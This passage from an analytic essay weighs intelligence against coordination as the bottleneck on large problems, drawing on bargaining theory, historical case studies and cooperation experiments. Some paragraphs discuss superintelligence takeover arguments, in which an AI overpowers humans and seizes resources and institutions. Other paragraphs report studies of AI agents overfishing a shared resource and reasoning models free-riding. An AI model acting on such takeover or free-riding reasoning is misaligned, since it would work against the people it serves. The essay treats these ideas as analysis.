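A perfect procedure would have d = 0 and a gain of 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best procedure people can use has d = 1/4. Its gain is 1/6 − 1/32 + 1/192, or 9/64, which is about 84 percent of the perfect procedure's gain. About 44 percent of the worthwhile trades don't happen, but these are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains.

One simple procedure does this well. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer. If both bargain as well as possible, the seller asks for 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a total gain of 0.2.

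Greater intelligence would not have saved this deal, because the theorem already assumes that both people reason perfectly. Two superintelligent negotiators would shade their prices by the same amount, and a superintelligent designer could not write better rules for them. A subsidy from an outsider could prevent the loss, but it would have to be at least 1/6, which is as much as the trading is worth. Forcing both people to take part would also work. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier research on procedures that need no subsidy and always give the object to whoever values it more, but under these some people expect to do worse than if they had refused to take part.

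Schottmüller (2023) notes in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* that the inefficiency would disappear if both people learned both values. An auditor whom both sides trusted could therefore verify and disclose the values, eliminating a loss that no amount of bargaining skill can remove. A participant clever enough to work out the other side's value from its behavior could also eliminate it. A buyer who knew the seller's minimum could offer slightly more, and the trade would go through whenever it was worthwhile, provided the seller believed the offer was final, though the buyer would keep nearly all of the gain.

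Knowing less can also help, because people with less private information have less to hide. Schottmüller considers a buyer who learns only whether the object is worth more than 1/3 to them, and a seller who learns only whether it is worth less than 2/3 to them. A fixed price of 1/2 then captures 89 percent of the available gain, more than the best procedure can when both know their own values exactly.

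Gottardi and Mezzetti's *Shuttle diplomacy* (2024) shows how a mediator can use this. The mediator sets a price of 0.5 and visits the buyer and seller repeatedly, helping each learn a little more about their own value. At each visit, they learn whether their value is at the very top or very bottom of the range still possible. The first to learn that it is decides whether to trade at 0.5. For example, a buyer whose value turns out to be 0.9 knows that the seller's must be lower, so buying is the right choice for both. This captures the whole 1/6.

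However, the parties must start out largely ignorant of what the deal is worth to them. That is plausible in a lawsuit over a new legal question. In 2019, for example, a judge asked the mediator Ken Feinberg to help settle the claims of more than 13,000 plaintiffs that the weed killer Roundup had caused their cancer. Such ignorance is less plausible for a union that has already polled its members about what they would accept. An AI mediator would face the same limit unless it could verify what each side told it.

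Economists call the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and checking and enforcing a deal "transaction costs". Ronald Coase famously argued that if these costs were zero, people would bargain their way to an efficient result whoever held the legal rights to begin with. Private information interferes with this. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) extends the 1983 theorem and finds that, for some standard kinds of preferences, even the best procedure is biased toward leaving things as they are, such as keeping an existing water system instead of replacing it.

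Some institutions avoid much of the problem. Schottmüller cites earlier results showing that the loss shrinks toward zero in a market with many buyers and sellers. He also cites results showing that two people may be able to reach an efficient deal if each owns part of the object from the start. A clever adviser could recommend arrangements like these. But a city usually has one water authority and one union, so it can't turn the negotiation into a market.

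### Promises that nobody can enforce

A deal can also fail when neither side has anything to hide. Fearon examines this in the case of war, which is puzzling because fighting is costly. In his example, two states have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two states c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both would prefer any split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B to war.

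Leaders may miss such a deal because they are irrational, or because the war would harm their citizens rather than themselves. Fearon sets these explanations aside and asks what could stop rational leaders who do consider the harm from reaching a deal. One of his two main answers is private information that leaders have reasons to misrepresent, as buyers and sellers do when they bargain over a price. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders were not persuaded, since they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. Ten years earlier, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe its claims about its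 army, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

His other answer is the commitment problem. A deal exists that both sides would prefer to war, but at least one side will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can force that side to keep it. Suppose two states share a territory that yields $100 a year forever. Both value each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth $1,000 today. State A has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year, but its army is growing, and from next year its chance will be 80 percent. War costs each side $100, and the winner takes the territory.

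If B attacks now, it can expect $600 ($700 minus the $100 cost), and A can expect $200. Both would do better with a permanent split of $30 a year for A and $70 for B, worth $300 to A and $700 to B. But from next year A will be strong enough to demand $90 a year, and B will accept the remaining $10 because by then it could get no more by fighting. Even if A hands over the entire $100 this year, peace is worth only $190 to B, so B attacks.

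Two states can have reason to fight even when neither has misunderstood anything. Suppose state A will soon be stronger than state B. B fears the peace it will have to accept then, not an attack, and a brilliant adviser to B would recommend war. Repeated interaction often helps people cooperate, but it doesn't help when one betrayal can be fatal. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who each can't credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. They need someone like a sheriff to enforce the peace.

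An adviser can still look for ways to change the situation. Fearon points out that A has a reason to give away some of the sources of its future strength if this will prevent the attack, and that European powers which gained territory used to compensate their rivals similarly. In Fukuyama's city, the union may not trust a promise to support laid-off workers for twenty years, because the next mayor could cancel it, but it might accept the money in advance. Ingenuity helps in these cases as long as the city has the cash or the rising state has something it can reliably hand over. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to states that fear a rival will build superintelligence first.

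### Wanting different things

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone trusted one another and told the truth. Suppose a bridge can carry 1,000 cars at eight in the morning, and 1,200 drivers want to cross then. Today they all turn up and queue. A perfect traffic system could remove the queue by giving each driver a departure time, and everyone might save time on the road. But 200 of them would still have to cross at some other time, and no amount of intelligence can determine which 200 it should be. A toll would mostly delay people with little money, and a lottery would delay some nurses. Favoring nurses would require someone to decide whose job matters most.

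Poleg is most interested in this part of the traffic problem. In his view, people have not settled who should make such decisions, whose trips should come first, or how to treat anyone who won't comply. He adds that "most humans do not want to be optimized" and would rather be respected, consulted or left alone. Compensation may satisfy people who object to the delay, but it may not satisfy those who object to taking orders from a traffic system.

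A reader asked Poleg whether this applies inside a company, where people have different goals but agreed when they joined to let others coordinate them. Joining doesn't remove the conflict between their goals, but it settles in advance who gives way. This may be why a delivery firm can route its own vans as it likes, while a city can't route its drivers.

Conflicts that look impossible to settle often have a possible compromise. One of Fearon's examples is the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. The rival candidates could in principle have taken turns, but that would have broken too many conventions to work. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that can't be divided are really commitment problems. The candidates could have drawn lots for the throne,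 but the loser's supporters might not have accepted the result.

A clever adviser could therefore shrink this group of problems. It could find new compromises, show that some quarrels are really about facts, or reduce the number of people who have to lose, perhaps by persuading a few large employers to start work at nine. The remaining problems are disagreements about what matters, and the person who gives way may have made no mistake that anybody could correct.

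A cleverer participant, however, could end a conflict by winning it. The superintelligence risk argument describes such a conflict between humans and an AI whose goals are incompatible with theirs.

### Why people who fear superintelligence accept most of this

People who warn about superintelligence already know this. Alexander's essay describes fourteen traps, including arms races, overpopulation and the way scientists publish. In most of them, competitors can get ahead by giving up something they value. Those who refuse lose out, and eventually everyone has given it up and nobody is ahead. He calls this process Moloch, after the demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and remarks that people of ordinary intelligence can design a better society than the one they live in. They can't get there because each of them is already responding sensibly to their incentives. Poleg made much the same point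 twelve years later.

Yudkowsky's book contains an example at least as good as Fukuyama's water system. Some newborns can't digest food, so hospitals feed them intravenously, and for decades American hospitals used a formula whose only fat was soybean oil. In one comparison Yudkowsky cites, among babies who already had liver damage, 37 percent of those kept on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9 percent of those given fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one hospital in the country could provide the fish oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

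Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. Decision-makers may gain nothing from getting the decision right. People who know better may be unable to prove it to the decision-makers. Or a system may be broken in several places at once, so that no one can improve it alone. He considers this last cause, which resembles the assurance problem, the most important.

Someone can believe all this and still expect a superintelligence to be able to overpower humanity. Coordination failures arise among many parties with separate goals, and a single AI, or many copies of one with the same goal, would face far fewer of them internally. Alexander's argument relies on this. He thinks new technology makes the traps worse by giving competitors more ways to sacrifice what they value, and that the only lasting escape is to give something power over all the competitors. He hopes this will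 be a superintelligence that shares human values. If it doesn't share them, he expects coordinating against it to be useless, because it would have more power than everyone else combined. He thinks several competing superintelligences would be even worse.

Coordination failures among humans can even strengthen the warning about superintelligence. If our civilization takes decades to change the fat in a hospital formula, it may also fail to stop companies from racing to build dangerous AI, or to organize a defense once they have built it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists planning, persuasion and coordination among the abilities in which a superintelligence would surpass us, and predicts that it would use them to take control of resources and institutions.

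The weak point in this reply is its assumption that something can stand above all competition. Alexander compares it to an absolute monarch, who has no rivals and so can ignore everyone else's incentives. But real monarchs depend on generals and officials, and have to keep them loyal. If an AI also needed human helpers, it would have to bargain with them, and it would face the same problems of private information and doubtful promises as anyone else.

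## Large problems examined as test cases

If poor coordination is what limits progress on large problems, then in past cases somebody should have known a workable solution long before it was widely used, and the delay should have ended when people became better able to act together. If a new tool or discovery ended the delay instead, then knowledge was at least part of what was missing.

### City water in Phnom Penh

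Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, had many of the problems of Fukuyama's city and overcame them. Its first treatment plant dates from 1895, and until the late 1960s residents had water of reasonable quality 24 hours a day. Two decades of turmoil then ruined the system, according to Biswas and Tortajada's *Water Supply of Phnom Penh* (2009). The Khmer Rouge, who ruled from 1975 to 1979, killed the people who knew how to run it or sent them to work on farms, and the utility lost all its records. Trade sanctions later made spare parts scarce. By 1992 the treatment plants could produce only 63,000 cubic meters a day, down from 140,000.

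In 1993 the utility earned nothing from 72 percent of the water it produced. Some leaked, and people took some through illegal connections. Only 12 percent of customers had meters, according to Southeast Asia Infrastructure's *Extraordinary makeover of PPWSA*. Global Water Partnership's *Cambodia Sharing the Reform Process* adds that about 40 percent of customers paid their bills, that revenue covered about half of running costs, and that nepotism was widespread.

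That year Ek Sonn Chan took over as director. His team fixed leaks, installed meters and made customers pay. *Phnom Penh Water Supply From Devastation to Leadership* (Ek, Vermersch and Vaughan, 2012) accepts that these priorities may look like "common sense", but says they were hard to carry out given the city's starting point. *On tap* (McPherson, 2013) reports that one difficulty was a three-star general with 30 bodyguards who didn't have a water meter.

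A shorter paper, also called *Water Supply of Phnom Penh* (2010), reports that by 2008 the share of water that earned nothing had fallen to about 6 percent and annual production had risen by 437 percent. The utility was therefore selling about 18 times as much water as in 1993. Cutting the losses would have more than tripled sales even without extra production.

The utility also avoided some of the conflicts in Fukuyama's example. According to *Cambodia* (2009), its staff per thousand connections fell from 22 in 1993 to 4 in 2006. But connections rose from 26,000 to over 138,000 by 2005, so total staff can hardly have changed, and growth made the utility efficient without mass layoffs. Many residents also had good reason to accept the new charges. One woman in an LAist story had been paying a dollar a day for dirty water from a truck, and now paid about four dollars a month for a tap at home.

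Phnom Penh supports the critics in that the engineering was decades old. However, the city also needed peace, foreign money and trained staff. In 1994 Ek had to spend five days with international lenders and donors to ask for $10 million. Nor did he wait for the whole city to agree on a plan. Much of what he supplied was planning, record-keeping and persistence, and an intelligent adviser could help with at least the first two. It could not have made the general accept a meter. (The figures come largely from the utility itself, though Biswas and Tortajada checked them for consistency and interviewed customers, including people in the slums.)

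### Smallpox

Edward Jenner introduced his smallpox vaccine in 1798, and the world's last natural outbreak took place in Somalia in October 1977. Nearly two centuries passed between the solution and its full use, which seems to match what the critics describe.

For most of that time, though, the vaccine worked poorly in hot countries because the liquid form lost its strength within days without refrigeration. Freeze-dried vaccine kept for more than a month even in the tropics, according to *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's official history. Laboratories had made dried vaccine since the 1920s, but it was difficult to produce until the 1950s, when Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in England perfected a way to make it in bulk. According to an account in Healio (2013), temperate countries with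 even modest health services could eliminate smallpox with the fragile liquid vaccine. Their delay was mostly a failure of organization. In the tropics, a practical solution existed for only about two decades before the disease disappeared.

Politics took up about half of those two decades. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, another chapter of the official history, describes how the organization's member governments rejected eradication as unrealistic in 1955. They adopted it unanimously in 1959, after a Soviet proposal, but provided very little money. In 1966 they approved $2.4 million for the first year of a serious campaign, by two votes more than the required two-thirds majority. The American share was about $800,000. The United States was then spending at least $20 million a year on routine vaccination at home, which eradication would make unnecessary.

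The economist Scott Barrett calculates that the benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the costs. He argues that, in theory, governments should not have been tempted to leave such a project to others. Yet raising the money was a struggle throughout, and Barrett (2007) concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the campaign "very nearly failed". This counts in the critics' favor, because even an overwhelming case for cooperation evidently doesn't guarantee it.

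The smallpox eradication campaign began in 1967, when 31 countries or territories still had the disease and 10 to 15 million people caught it each year. It reached its goal in under eleven years, partly because of a better needle. Benjamin Rubin, of the American company Wyeth, had ground down the eye of a sewing needle, leaving two prongs that held a drop of vaccine. This "bifurcated" needle made the vaccine go four times as far, and even vaccinators who could not read learned to use it easily. *Lessons and Benefits*, from the same official history, reports that the needle and the freeze-dried vaccine had a remarkable effect even in countries that could not run a fully satisfactory program. In those countries, better tools partly made up for poor organization.

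The 1959 plan was based on the assumption that a country needed to vaccinate 80 percent of its people. In western and central Africa, the campaign's teams found that smallpox spread more slowly than most experts had thought, and that they could do a great deal to control it by finding outbreaks quickly and containing them. Of the 21 countries in the program there, 17 were free of smallpox within two years.

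The governments that backed smallpox eradication had also committed themselves in 1955 to eradicating malaria. They gave the malaria campaign far more money and enthusiasm, but it failed. Smallpox had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognize, and one vaccination gave long protection. Health workers had nothing as good against malaria. The two campaigns aren't fully comparable, because the malaria campaign left out Africa south of the Sahara, but the lack of good tools against malaria was at least as serious a problem as any lack of agreement.

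### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The remedy was obvious, but many uses of CFCs had no cheap replacement. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments made this a complete ban. Every country has joined the treaty, and the world has stopped making and using about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls.

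DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely dropped the work when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it announced that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. So its chemists already had promising candidates, but these were more expensive than CFCs, and no customer would pay extra to protect an ozone layer that everyone shares.

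After countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, companies found replacements for CFCs faster than most people had expected. Some electronics manufacturers that had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent switched to water or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. These discoveries made it cheaper for governments to accept stricter limits, which in turn gave companies more reason to keep looking. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and, from 1990, provided money for poorer countries that joined.

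Asking whether agreement or invention saved the ozone layer is therefore misleading. A machine that found a substitute as cheap as CFCs in 1975 might have made much of the treaty unnecessary, but finding only the substitutes DuPont already knew about would have changed little.

### Climate and solar power

Climate agreements have achieved much less. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries promised to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and developing countries had no targets. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a 2020 paper on cooperation between countries, notes that theory and experiments had predicted dividing the burden this way would not work. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target, and the United States has left it twice. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels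 are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990.

Solar cells offered a way to generate electricity without emitting carbon dioxide long before the Kyoto Protocol; Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954. But in 1976 solar panels cost more than $100 per watt in today's money, so a government that relied on them would have made its citizens much poorer for a climate benefit shared by the whole world. By 2020 the price was well under 50 cents per watt. Between 2010 and 2023 the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 percent, and in many places it is now cheaper than electricity from new coal or gas plants.

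The fall in the price of solar panels changed what each country gains by acting alone. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, mostly because households and factories wanted to avoid expensive, unreliable grid power. They didn't need to care about the climate or know whether anyone else was cutting emissions.

Cheap solar panels have probably done more than any promise made at Kyoto to align a country's own interest with the world's, but they have not solved climate change. They produce no power at night, new transmission lines need permission from the people who live along them, and solar power does little about emissions from cattle or cement. Fossil fuel emissions reached another record in 2025.

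### Covid vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. Two days later, Moderna and scientists at the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their vaccine. The first volunteer received it in March, and the main trial of 30,000 people began in July. The American regulator authorized the vaccine on December 18, about eleven months after the design was settled.

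Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in two days in January 2020, but nobody knew then whether the design would work. The German company CureVac also made a messenger RNA vaccine, and its trial found that it prevented only about 48 percent of cases, compared with 94 percent for Moderna's. Moderna's trial had to run until enough volunteers caught Covid, and the final analysis rested on 196 cases. Kelly's point about experiments explains this delay better than any failure to cooperate. A machine that could have reliably predicted the result would have saved months, so the fast design does not prove, as is often claimed, that intelligence was not what held the vaccine up. The two-day figure is also misleading because years of research on related viruses had already shown how to build the protein that the vaccine uses.

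Before Covid, the fastest vaccine to develop was the one for mumps, which took about four years. Governments helped speed up Covid vaccines by paying companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked, which no company would have wanted to do entirely at its own expense.

Governments cooperated much less over distribution. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but only reached its first billion in January 2022. Rich countries had bought up much of the early supply. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries. *The Corona-Pandemic* had warned in 2020 that an outbreak anywhere put every country at risk. Technology also mattered, because Pfizer's vaccine at first had to be stored at about −70°C. As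 with smallpox, a vaccine that tolerated heat would have been easier for weak health systems to distribute.

### Mathematics, where little agreement is necessary

If the critics are right, intelligence should produce results quickly where people don't have to agree, and mathematics is a test case. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls the best systems superhuman at finding such solutions. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems.

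The cost was also low. In October, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

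Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Their objection made no difference to the proofs, whereas the water utility in Phnom Penh would have remained broke if residents had refused to pay for water.

These results refute the broadest form of the coordination thesis, that a lack of intelligence no longer limits anything important. They fit the narrower form, that the need for people to act together limits what intelligence can achieve. But mathematics differs from supplying a city with water in other ways too. A mathematician needs no laboratory, pipes or vaccine factory, and a computer can check many of the proofs. The comparison shows that intelligence can achieve a lot when nothing else is in short supply, but it doesn't show which of the obstacles absent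 from mathematics matters most.

Mathematicians may also be developing a coordination problem. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), compares good open problems to a nonrenewable resource that people are mining. Even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now lead others to rush to solve it first with AI. Mathematicians therefore have less reason to share promising ideas, though the whole field benefits when they do. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas.

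### Making cooperation cheap

The best reply to the coordination thesis is that invention can shrink or remove a coordination problem by making cooperation require little sacrifice, even if nobody becomes more trusting or public-spirited.

Scott Alexander describes a lake with a thousand fish farms, where a filter costs its owner $300 a month and is worth $1 a month to each farm. If a group of farms agrees that every member will run a filter, each member pays $300 and gets back $1 for every farm in the group, so the agreement is worth making only if more than 300 farms join. In general, if a filter costs c and is worth b to each farm, the group must have more than c/b members.

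| Monthly cost of a filter | Smallest group that gains by agreeing |
|---|---|
| $300 | 301 farms |
| $30 | 31 farms |
| $3 | 4 farms |
| 90 cents | 1 farm |

At $30, the owners still have a collective action problem, because each would rather let the other 30 pay. But 31 owners can watch one another far more easily than 301 can. At 90 cents the problem is gone, since an owner gains by running a filter whatever the others do. An inventor might also find a way to turn the waste into fertilizer that sells for more than the filter costs. In many places, solar panels now benefit their owners whatever others do, because they supply electricity the owners would otherwise have to buy.

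*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, argues that problems like climate change and poverty persist partly because a great many self-interested parties would have to change what they do. A superintelligence would need to find solutions that are effective and morally acceptable to everyone, with limited time and resources. According to the chapter, it might find a fairly cheap climate solution that is easy to put in place, but there is a significant chance that it won't. The chapter concludes that people should not accelerate AI development, and make climate change worse in the process, in the hope that a superintelligence will repair the damage.

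That conclusion is sensible even if the chance of a cheap solution is good, because relying on an invention that nobody has made is a bad idea. But the chapter's requirement that solutions be acceptable to everyone is too strict. The 1966 budget that paid for smallpox eradication passed even though twenty-six governments voted against it.

Critics can answer that invention often depends on coordination. Solar panels became cheap largely because governments subsidized them when they were still a bad buy. German consumers paid higher electricity bills for years, and Chinese manufacturers then built enormous factories that lowered the price further. DuPont's substitutes came only after regulation. On this view, people solved an earlier coordination problem rather than escaping the need to coordinate.

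Making solar power cheap was a much smaller coordination problem than agreeing on emission cuts. A handful of governments, acting mostly for their own reasons, made it cheap for nearly 200 countries that had never agreed on binding cuts for all of them. A superintelligence might make this kind of early support less necessary by further reducing the cost of research, but it would help less with the part of the price fall that came from building more and bigger factories.

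The critics' argument is stronger for inventions that create new coordination problems. CFCs were invented in the late 1920s as a safe replacement for refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. Many of the chemicals that later replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to negotiate another agreement to reduce them. Making an action cheap can also be dangerous when people disagree about whether anyone should take it. By some estimates, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet for a few billion dollars a year. One government could afford to do this without anyone's consent, and other countries might blame it for their droughts. Hostile parties can also use inventions that let well-meaning ones act without agreement.

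For some problems, too, no invention can make cooperation easy. A new vaccine can make it easier to protect everyone, but people still have to decide who should get the first million doses. A machine that doubled the supply would still help considerably by shortening the dispute.

### The problems that drop off the list

People who say that intelligence is not the bottleneck usually begin with today's large problems, which are the ones that earlier ingenuity failed to remove. Smallpox no longer appears on lists of great unsolved problems, and the ozone layer rarely does.

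Suppose a society starts with 100 large problems, half of which mainly need a new idea and half of which mainly need agreement. Over a century it solves 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second, so 40 of the 50 left mainly need agreement. Someone who looked only at the unsolved problems would conclude that four-fifths of large problems are coordination problems, and might wrongly infer that ideas had never mattered much.

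Similarly, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems posed by Paul Erdős, hoped that modern techniques would clear away many of the more obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Mathematicians could learn a lot from that core about the limits of present methods, but a visitor to the site who saw only the core would underestimate what those methods had already done.

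The choice of examples adds to the bias. Fukuyama and Poleg point to water, traffic and housing because people already know what would help. A list of problems with known solutions contains few that need a new idea. Alzheimer's disease, which has no known solution, would give a different impression. People may also leave a problem off the list because they have stopped thinking of it as one. The official history of smallpox eradication suggests that many people had silently accepted the disease as inevitable. Many now think of aging in the same way.

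Critics have a good answer to part of this. Superintelligence is supposed to help with the problems that remain, so if most of those require agreement, it hardly matters why they are the ones left. The eradication of smallpox, for example, does not help a city that lacks clean water.

But sorting the remaining problems by whether a solution is "known" can mislead. In 1976 a critic could truthfully have said that engineers knew how to make electricity from sunlight and that governments merely lacked the will to pay for it. Solar panels then cost $100 a watt, so paying for it would have taken a great deal of political will.

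## Whether more intelligence produces more coordination

Fukuyama returned to the water problem in March 2026 in another essay for Persuasion, *What AI Hypists Miss*. In its opening, quoted on John Naughton's blog in *Friday 27 March, 2026*, he says he has spent a decade teaching cases on why South Asian cities such as Hyderabad and Dhaka struggle to supply water. He argues that the problem is not simply a lack of money, because international development institutions have been willing to fund water projects for years. This strengthens his original example, in which the city might just have been poor.

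The essay reportedly divides policy work into finding the problem, choosing a solution and carrying it out. According to Orange Pill Wiki's *The Three Circles of Policy*, a largely machine-written reference page, Fukuyama thinks AI is good at finding problems and solutions but of limited help in carrying solutions out, partly because a language model can't contact the people involved or come up with resources.

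Companies now sell AI agents that send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect, so an inability to act is no longer a good reason to think AI is of little use in carrying out policy. An agent working for a city could write to every shopkeeper on a street, answer their questions and pay them compensation, but it could not commit the city to a promise or make the shopkeepers believe one. If AI is of little use in carrying out policy, it must be because people don't trust it or because it has no authority.

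Trust is hard to create on purpose. In an August 2026 conversation with Mounk, Fukuyama said that ambitious young progressives in the 1930s wanted to run federal agencies, while today's law graduates join firms that sue the government to stop it from doing things. Mounk called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because distrust makes it hard for the government to get anything done, which then gives people good reason to distrust it. A visible success might break that circle, but no argument will, however clever. In Phnom Penh, residents started paying for water once it came out of the tap.

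Authority may be less of an obstacle than Fukuyama suggests. He himself warns that people are going to delegate too much authority to machines, and if they do, an AI will not need to win it from anyone.

### Cleverer people in repeated games

The best evidence that intelligence itself helps people cooperate comes from a laboratory experiment by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They gave participants a test of abstract reasoning, sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, and had the members of each group play a prisoner's dilemma with one another. These were the payoffs, with the player's own first:

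| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| Player defects | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

After each round there was a 75 percent chance that the same two people would play again, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Defecting against a cooperative partner earns a player 2 more points in that round than cooperating would. But if the partner then defects for the rest of the match, the player can expect 125 points, compared with 192 if both had kept cooperating.

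The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over many matches, the higher-scoring groups rose to almost full cooperation, while cooperation in the lower-scoring groups declined. An earlier version of the study traced the gap to small differences in how players responded when a partner had just cooperated, which added up over time. It also reported that the two groups behaved alike in a treatment where matches were likely to end sooner. Agreeable and conscientious people cooperated more too, but only for a while.

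The clever players cooperated more because they were better at seeing that gaining 2 points now would lose them far more later, and at acting on this consistently. They were not especially kind. *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), by the economist Garett Jones, had found a similar pattern in prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities over more than four decades. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an entrance exam. But universities also differ in many other ways, so the later experiment is more convincing.

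A superintelligence would be dealing with people much less intelligent than itself. *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) came a little closer to that situation by mixing high and low scorers. The mixed groups cooperated more overall than the separated ones. Low scorers gained from the mixing and high scorers lost, and the high scorers adopted harsher strategies than they used among themselves. This is mildly encouraging for the less intelligent side, but the gap between two students is a poor guide to the gap between a person and a superintelligence, and the players in the game had equal power to hurt each other.

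Groups have to share information and divide up work, as well as be willing to cooperate. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 699 people in groups of two to five a range of tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. This general performance correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated somewhat more strongly with the members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and groups where a few people did most of the talking performed worse.

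Critics of superintelligence forecasts favor this study, but other researchers dispute it. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Riedl and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* and concluded that how members work together matters more than how skilled they are. In any case, a correlation of 0.26 is not much larger than one of 0.19. Everyone in these groups also wanted the group to do well, so we can't learn much from these studies about a union and a water authority.

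### AI agents with a shared resource

AI agents have played similar games among themselves. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues put five agents in charge of a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit. The agents could each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

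Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the lake, and even the best model sustained its resource in fewer than 54 percent of runs. More powerful models did better. Results also improved when the agents could talk to each other, or when their instructions included the question of what would happen if everyone fished the same way. At that point, it was reasonable to predict that further progress in AI would solve the problem.

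The next year brought evidence against this. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In one game each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them in a pool, which doubles and is then shared equally. This is what a player ends up with:

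| | The other three give | The other three keep |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives | 200 | 50 |
| Player keeps | 250 | 100 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, gave its points 96 percent of the time, while the company's reasoning model o1 did so 20 percent of the time. Instructing GPT-4o to reason in steps also made it give less often. In repeated games that mixed the two kinds of model, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

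Keeping the points is correct if the game is played once and the player cares only about its own score. So the result conflicts less with the human experiment than it first seems to. Better reasoning makes a player more likely to do what benefits it, and in the game of Proto and colleagues, cooperating benefited a player because the partner could retaliate.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had AI agents play a repeated game in which they could join an institution that let members punish free-riders. When Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) ran the original game with people, most were reluctant to join at first, but nearly all eventually did and contributed almost everything they had. Several ordinary language models also sustained high cooperation, but the o1 reasoning models struggled to and missed gains they could have had. Perhaps they could find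 the selfish move but couldn't see that cooperating would earn them more, in which case a better model would do what people did. Cooperation may instead depend on what developers train a model to value and have little to do with reasoning ability. These models are now old, so their scores are not a reliable description of current ones.

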